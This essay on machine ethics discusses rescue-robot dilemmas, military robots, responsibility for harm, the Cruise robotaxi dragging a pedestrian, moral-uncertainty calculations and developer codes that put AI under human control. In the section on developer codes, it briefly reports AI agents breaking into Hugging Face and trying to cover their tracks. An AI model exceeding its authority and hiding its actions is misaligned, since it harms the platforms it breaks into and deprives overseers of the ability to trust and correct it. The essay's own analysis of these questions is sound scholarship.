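Compassion can also stop people from taking part in atrocities. In 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw US soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. A robot that strictly obeyed the laws of war would not have killed the villagers either, but it might not have risked anything to protect them.

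George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War is a harder case for Arkin. An enemy soldier ran across open ground holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was allowed to shoot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked too much like a fellow human being. A robot that followed only the laws of war would have had no reason to spare him.

Machines can disobey orders too. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* discusses systems that reject an instruction to serve a higher goal, as a chatbot does when it refuses to explain how to make mustard gas. But someone has to choose the higher goal. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after orders to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within a week. A ruler with an army of robots could remove any rule against firing on crowds before giving the order.

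Giving the robots compassion would not solve this problem if the ruler could remove it too. Human soldiers are harder to misuse partly because they have feelings, but also because nobody can quickly change all their consciences.

### What did the robot owe Sarah?

The robot at the river didn't need compassion to work out the odds, but it seems to lack any response to having left Sarah behind. In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will be sorry it happened, but the driver will feel something different, because *he* did it. Williams called this agent-regret. People will rightly try to convince the driver that he was not to blame, but Williams thought we would have some doubts about a driver who was convinced too easily.

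Williams's earlier paper *Ethical Consistency* (1965) discusses people who have two duties and can fulfil only one. Finding out that one of two conflicting beliefs is true gives us a reason to abandon the other, but choosing to fulfil one duty doesn't show that the other never existed. Philosophers call what is left of the unfulfilled duty a moral remainder. It can give someone a reason to apologise, explain or make amends, as well as to feel regret.

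The robot did not put Sarah in the water, so its case is closer to a conflict of duties than to the lorry driver's accident. If its designers had programmed it to go back for Sarah and explain itself to her parents, and it did both without feeling anything, would it have failed her?

If a human rescuer behaved like this, we would probably suspect that they had never cared about Sarah, because people who care usually grieve. This reasoning doesn't apply to a machine that cannot grieve, because it would not grieve even if it had given her claim its proper weight. Better evidence would be how long it searched for her and whether it would have gone to her first if the odds had been reversed.

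Regret may also matter in itself. A child's death is terrible, and perhaps anyone who responds to it without sorrow responds inadequately, however well they behave. Sarah's parents might understandably feel this way if they learned that the robot felt nothing when it offered condolences. A human rescuer could have shared their loss. But it is hard to blame the robot for not offering sorrow it never had. If it chose rightly and did everything it could afterwards, it did not wrong Sarah, although her death still deserved someone's regret.

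Other people could feel that regret. An engineer who decided that the robot should go by the odds effectively chose, long before the crash, to leave behind someone in Sarah's position. The engineer may have done nothing wrong, but if they heard about Sarah and shrugged, we would have the same doubts about them that Williams had about the untroubled driver. In a learned system, thousands of raters, writers and engineers may have influenced the choice, so each could easily think they had little to do with it.

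### Who answers for the harm?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers might not have intended or foreseen it, the commander could not have controlled it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Other philosophers call this a responsibility gap. But in the paper about Adam, Sparrow says that the designers, the users or both become responsible for whatever a machine does in situations they could not anticipate. The two claims are compatible if being responsible can mean having to answer for harm without deserving blame. A tiger's owner, for example, may have to compensate its victims even after taking every precaution.

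Some philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think it matters more whether such weapons distribute the risks of war fairly than who is responsible for the killings.

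Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that idea and ordered the airline to compensate him.

Véliz fears that calling machines moral agents will encourage this kind of excuse and make companies more reckless. This is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it isn't evidence that machines lack moral agency. Even if a machine were a moral agent, its makers could still be responsible for what it does, just as a hospital can be liable for a nurse's negligence even though the nurse is a moral agent.

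Véliz also points out that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that blame could still be useful. Military robots will make mistakes, so they should be able to recognise when people blame them and respond appropriately. A machine could do this by learning from the criticism, without suffering. But victims often want the wrongdoer to understand what they went through, and a machine that only corrects its behaviour may not give them that.

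### Should anyone build moral machines?

Some critics would avoid these problems by not building artificial moral agents, meaning robots that do their own moral reasoning. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual reasons for building them and find none convincing. One reason given is that such machines are inevitable because robots will work where lives are at stake. But a machine can work there without making the moral decisions. For example, a system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, and a human operator decides what to do.

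Another reason given for building moral machines is that they would be less likely to hurt people. The critics answer that we make lawnmowers safer by putting guards on them, not by teaching them ethics. They would describe a robot that avoids hurting people as safe rather than moral, because calling it moral invites people to believe that it cares about them. They also worry that people would lose the skill of making moral decisions if they left those decisions to machines. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

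One of their examples arguably supports the other side. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. They use this to show how hard it is to decide when a machine should overrule a person. But the car is just following a simple safety rule, and it traps her because it can't take into account why she is driving. An override button might help her, and so might a machine with more moral sensitivity.

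Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2020) that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They wanted the debate to focus on which kinds of machine suit which purposes, instead of whether to build any. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (2021), Sison and Redín agree with the critics that such machines are not needed, but for a more basic reason. Following Aristotle, they distinguish voluntary action, which belongs to intelligent living beings, from production, and they class what machines do as production. They still welcome Formosa and Ryan's attention to context.

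Instead, the critics proposed restricting where unpredictable machines operate. They pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, can make surprising moves without endangering anyone, because it only plays Go. This solution doesn't work as well for a general-purpose language model, which may get questions about a mortgage, a child's medicine and a dying parent in the same hour. Its developers can forbid some topics, but they can't predict every conversation in which something morally important will come up.

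## What should a machine do in a moral conflict nobody planned for?

Designers can't predict every moral conflict a machine will face, but they can decide in advance what it should do when its instructions don't settle one. It could stop, apply the nearest rule it has, weigh the reasons from scratch or ask a person.

### Stopping

Stopping works when nobody comes to harm while the machine waits. A factory robot that detects a hand instead of sheet metal can stop until someone arrives, and an armed robot can hold its fire. At the river, stopping was the robot's worst option because both Spooner and Sarah would have drowned.

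Foot holds that the duty not to injure outweighs the duty to help. Her view gives a machine a good reason to stop when every way of continuing would injure someone, but no reason to stop when the machine could help one person without injuring another.

A moving machine also has to stop somewhere, and engineers can easily get that wrong.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the collision from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from engineering consultants. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and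 Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

The woman was crossing against the signal. A human driver in the next lane hit her at about 22 miles per hour, throwing her in front of the taxi, and then fled. The taxi's software had tracked her for more than half a minute and had predicted that her path might cross the other car's, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have prevented the impact, but the taxi began to respond about half a second later.

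The software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the taxi. Cruise had designed its taxis to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a crash, which in practice meant a stable stop out of the way of traffic. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over with the woman underneath. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the taxi to a stop. The software never recognised that anyone was there, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

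The manoeuvre made sense only if the software could tell where everyone was after a crash. Cruise staff said that expecting a car to keep track of a pedestrian through an impact like this one was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But the consultants conceded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

The software's representation of the situation contained no moral conflict. Its designers had already chosen between clearing the road quickly and making sure that nobody was in danger. Koopman suggests that they may have felt pressure from earlier incidents in which stranded Cruise taxis had blocked traffic. Even an ordinary stop could therefore do some harm, but dragging a person is far worse. If it were, for illustration, 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, a taxi should move only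 when the probability that nobody is underneath is above 99.99%. This taxi had just hit something that it was designed to treat as a possible person. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote help.

### Applying the nearest rule

The taxi in effect applied the nearest rule it had, which was to pull over, as is sensible after a scrape along the side. This works if the new case shares whatever made the rule right in earlier cases. It fails if the resemblance is superficial or the machine misreads the case, as the taxi did.

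The nearest rule for the robot at the river was probably triage. Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, describes how doctors turned triage into a procedure that less experienced staff can follow quickly. Once the medical profession accepted the procedure, its members no longer had to agonise over each casualty. A rescue robot that followed triage could benefit from the same speed and public acceptance. But triage doesn't account for a casualty who shouts at the medic to treat somebody else, so the robot would not have considered the best argument for going to Sarah.

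Applying the nearest rule also repeats any injustice in the cases it came from. Until 1992, Australian courts treated the country as having been unoccupied when settlers arrived. The High Court then held that this was wrong, because Aboriginal people already lived there. Indurkhya argues that a program based on past judgements could never have reached this decision, and that no system trained on past data could learn that slavery is wrong.

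This claim seems too strong for language models, which also train on the writings of people who disagreed with the courts. A model trained on everything in print in 1800 would have learned the abolitionists' arguments, but also the slaveholders' replies, and it would have needed some way to decide between them.

### Weighing rival moral views

A machine that weighs the reasons afresh has the same difficulty. Someone can know all the facts of a case and still not know which moral view of it is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports two reasons that Bogosian gave in 2017 for not building a machine on a single theory. Disagreement about which theory to use makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and with so many rival theories, any one of them is probably wrong.

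The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The designers give each moral view a credence, the probability that the view is correct, and every option gets a score under each view. For each option, the machine multiplies each score by the credence of the view it comes from and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose the robot at the river takes two views into account. One counts both lives equally, so going to Spooner scores 0.45 and going to Sarah scores 0.11. The other counts Sarah's life six times, so going to Spooner still scores 0.45 but going to Sarah scores 6 × 0.11 = 0.66. If the second view has a credence of *p*, the total for going to Sarah is:

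```
0.11 × (1 − p) + 0.66 × p = 0.11 + 0.55p
```

This is higher than 0.45 only if *p* is more than 61.8%. A bare majority is not enough, because a mistake is worse by the first view (0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34) than by the second (0.66 − 0.45 = 0.21).

*Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defends this method against two simpler ones. Under "My Favorite Theory", an agent follows the theory it finds most credible. Under "My Favorite Option", it does whatever is most likely to be right. When there are only two views, these methods give the same answer. If the robot had 55% credence in the second view, both would send it to Sarah, while expected choiceworthiness would send it to Spooner. The argument for Spooner is that a wrong choice would be worse under the less likely view than under the more likely one.

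That argument depends on measuring value in the same units under both views. But the claim that a child's life counts six times as much as an adult's could mean that Sarah's life matters six times as much as it does on the first view, or that Spooner's matters only a sixth as much. On the second reading, going to Spooner scores 0.45 ÷ 6 = 0.075 and going to Sarah scores 0.11, so the robot should go to Sarah only if this view has more than 90.7% credence. The two readings express the same moral opinion about this rescue but give very different thresholds.

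MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that the right method depends on how much information the theories provide. Some theories only rank options, others also measure how much better one option is than another, and some of those share a unit with another theory. They think an agent should maximise expected choiceworthiness only when the theories share a unit. For theories that measure value without a common unit, they discuss variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores so that all are equally spread out. If the robot did this for its two options, the same amount would be at stake on both views, so it should go to Sarah if the second view had more than half the credence.

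| How the robot puts the two views on one scale | Credence the second view needs for the robot to go to Sarah |
|---|---|
| Spooner's life has the same value in both | more than 61.8% |
| Sarah's life has the same value in both | more than 90.7% |
| Both views have the same amount at stake | more than 50% |

A theory that assigns very large numbers can also determine the decision by itself. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time either to protect a person who has collapsed in a burning room or to break down a door behind which there is a 50% chance of finding four people. Under a utilitarian theory, breaking down the door is better, with a score of −1 compared with −2 for protecting the visible person. Under a duty-based theory, the obligation to the visible person is nearly absolute, so breaking down the door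 scores −10,000 and protecting the person scores −1,000.

The robot has 99% credence in the utilitarian view, but the totals are −100.99 for the door and −11.98 for the visible person. It therefore goes to the visible person, following the duty-based view even though it rates that view as almost certainly false. If the duty-based scores were a hundred times smaller, it would go to the door instead. It is hard to see what could make either set of scores correct.

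Szabo and colleagues doubt that rescaling solves this, because some obligations are meant to outweigh almost anything. International law, for example, forbids torture whatever the consequences. They propose a weighted median, which puts the views' scores for an option in order and takes the score at the halfway point of the total credence. The firefighting robot would then go to the door. They prove that this method never lets a low-credence theory dominate. But when there are only two views, one with 51% credence decides everything, even if the chosen act is an atrocity according to the other.

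Somebody also has to set the credences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes a system that learns by trial and error to compromise between theories over a series of actions, but its credences are fixed from the start. Szabo and colleagues define a credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory. This definition might make a robot more acceptable to the public, but public support isn't evidence that a theory is true. In a slave-owning society, such a robot would have given a high credence to a theory that permitted slavery.

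None of this arithmetic would have helped the Cruise taxi, which lacked the one fact that mattered.

### Asking a person

A human operator may notice such a fact or know which moral view to act on. Asking the operator works if they answer in time, can see what matters and judge the case better than the machine would.

The taxi had good reason to ask its remote operators what to do before it moved. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would probably have done little harm. When emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the collision, they asked for the taxi to stay where it was until they had freed the woman. The operators also performed poorly. They had watched the collision and still classed it as minor, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, which heard about the crash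 from a bystander.

At the river, by contrast, asking would have taken time that neither Spooner nor Sarah had. Suppose the robot gives 50% credence to each of the two views in the first calculation, and an operator knows which one is right. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to go to Spooner, which scores 0.45. If asking takes long enough to cut both chances of survival by a tenth, they fall to 40.5% and 9.9%. Half the time the operator will send the robot to Spooner, and half the time to Sarah, so asking scores:

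```
0.5 × 0.405 + 0.5 × (6 × 0.099) = 0.4995
```

That is better than 0.45, so the robot should ask. But if the delay cuts both chances by a fifth, to 36% and 8.8%, asking scores 0.444, so the robot should go to Spooner immediately.

| Credence that Sarah's life counts six times | Largest cut in both chances that makes asking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 18.9% |
| 61.8% | 22.4% |
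| 80% | 11.0% |
| 95% | 2.6% |

The robot can justify the longest delay at 61.8%, where its calculation is a tie. When it is nearly sure, even a short call does more harm than good.

These figures overstate the benefit of asking an operator, because they assume the operator always knows the right answer, and no real operator does. An operator who was as unsure as the robot would only add delay. The robot could reduce the delay by setting off towards Spooner while it waited for a reply, if it could turn back quickly. Winfield's robot could not, and it kept turning back from one H-bot to the other.

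### What developers prescribe

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. The code strongly favours stopping and asking. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), it ranks above the deploying organisation's policies, which rank above the user's instructions. Nobody outside Microsoft can override the code's requirements for human control or its absolute constraints, which include a ban on helping with chemical weapons. A model must let people interrupt it, correct it and shut it down. It must not set its own goals, give itself more access or keep working after its authorisation runs out.

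Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking a rule. Within its fixed rules, the rulebook allows for judgement. When a request might lead to harm, the model should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be against the drawbacks of refusing a legitimate request.

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes test scenarios, two of which show what Microsoft wants in practice. In one, a model should stop a file transfer when someone tells it to, without undoing the steps it has already finished. Undoing them would be a further action that nobody requested, even though it may look harmless. Pulling over with a woman under the car was also a further action that nobody requested. In the other scenario, a model should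 decline to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. That would protect Adam, who slept well the night he let an app decide about his father.

A code like this one, which was not written for rescue robots, could prevent a robot from saving lives. Suppose a robot whose only job is to inspect bridges sees two cars sinking in a river. If the code forbade it to set its own goals and nobody answered its call, it would have to let both drivers drown. A robot authorised to carry out rescues could save either driver without breaking a rule, so the instruction to fail rather than break a rule would not help it choose between them.

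Microsoft openly accepts drawbacks of this general kind. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes the company's willingness to compromise on "ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability" for safety. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave a reason in an interview that appears in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*: in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had sometimes tried to cover their tracks. If a machine may exceed its authority whenever it judges this necessary, people depend entirely on its ability to recognise when it is. Office agents probably have far more chances to misjudge this than to save a life, so the strict rule seems sensible for them but much less sensible for a lifeguard.

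The draft describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Microsoft had not trained its current models on it and planned to use a revised version from 2027. SMARTmania's *Microsoft své AI přikázal, že se nikdy nesmí bránit vypnutí* notes that the document sets out no external checks or penalties, and that how strictly the company applies human oversight is sometimes configurable. Microsoft also acknowledges, according to InfoCom, that the behaviours it wants can conflict, so following the code will still require judgement.

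Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on judgement but includes a few absolute prohibitions. These restrict only what the model itself does, so it can always obey all of them at once by refusing. A robot can't always satisfy Asimov's First Law that way, because the law also forbids inaction. But the constitution adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects. It also advises the model to raise concerns before starting a task, because abandoning one halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, separates rules that no developer or user can override from defaults that give way to instructions or context.

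All three companies therefore use fixed rules for a few dangers that they can describe in advance, and judgement for most of what they can't. This division is reasonable as long as the fixed rules only forbid actions, because a rule that required the model to prevent harm would bring back the conflicts at the river.

### Reasons that people can accept

Whatever a machine does in an unforeseen conflict, its makers will have to explain it to people who have lost something. Indurkhya observes that people readily accept a formal procedure such as triage from doctors but resist a similar one from a machine. He concludes that machines must give explanations that people find psychologically compelling. Mycin, an early medical program, lacked good explanations, and the designers of its successor added them.

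A compelling explanation can still be false. A company could train a machine to tell the relatives whatever story best calmed them, even if it had nothing to do with why the machine acted. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested a better standard in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this standard, the makers need a principle they could defend to each person affected, including the person who does worst under it. They don't need everyone to agree, which would be too much to ask of grieving parents.

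The principle of rescuing whoever has the better odds does fairly well by this standard. Sarah's parents could object that the robot left their daughter to die, but somebody would have been left under any principle. Before the crash, nobody knew who would be in which car, and this principle gave everyone the best chance of surviving. Under it, the robot would also have gone to Sarah if her odds had been better.

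An explanation based on credences is harder to defend. Suppose the engineers told Sarah's parents that the robot had 60% credence in a view that favoured their daughter, but left her because the threshold was 61.8%. The parents could reasonably ask why the threshold was not 50%, and the engineers would have to admit that the figure depended on a choice of units. Designers may still need such calculations to compare policies, but they should then look for a principle they can state without exact percentages.

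The facts in the explanation also have to be the ones that mattered. Indurkhya cites Sonja Starr's objection to courts that use statistics about reoffending to set sentences. A judge needs to know how much a longer sentence would reduce the risk, not just how high the risk is. The robot's percentages are similarly incomplete if they leave out each person's chance of surviving without its help. If Spooner had a 36% chance of getting out by himself, rescuing him would have raised his chances by nine percentage points, to 45%. Rescuing Sarah, who had no chance alone, would have raised hers by 11. The robot should then have gone to Sarah, even though Spooner was four times as likely to survive if rescued.

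The makers also owe Spooner an explanation, even though he survived, because the robot did the opposite of what he told it to do. If they had considered cases like his and decided that a robot should not rely on what someone shouts from a sinking car, they could give him their reasoning, and he could dispute it. If they had never thought of such cases, they could truthfully tell him so, but that would not justify what the robot did.
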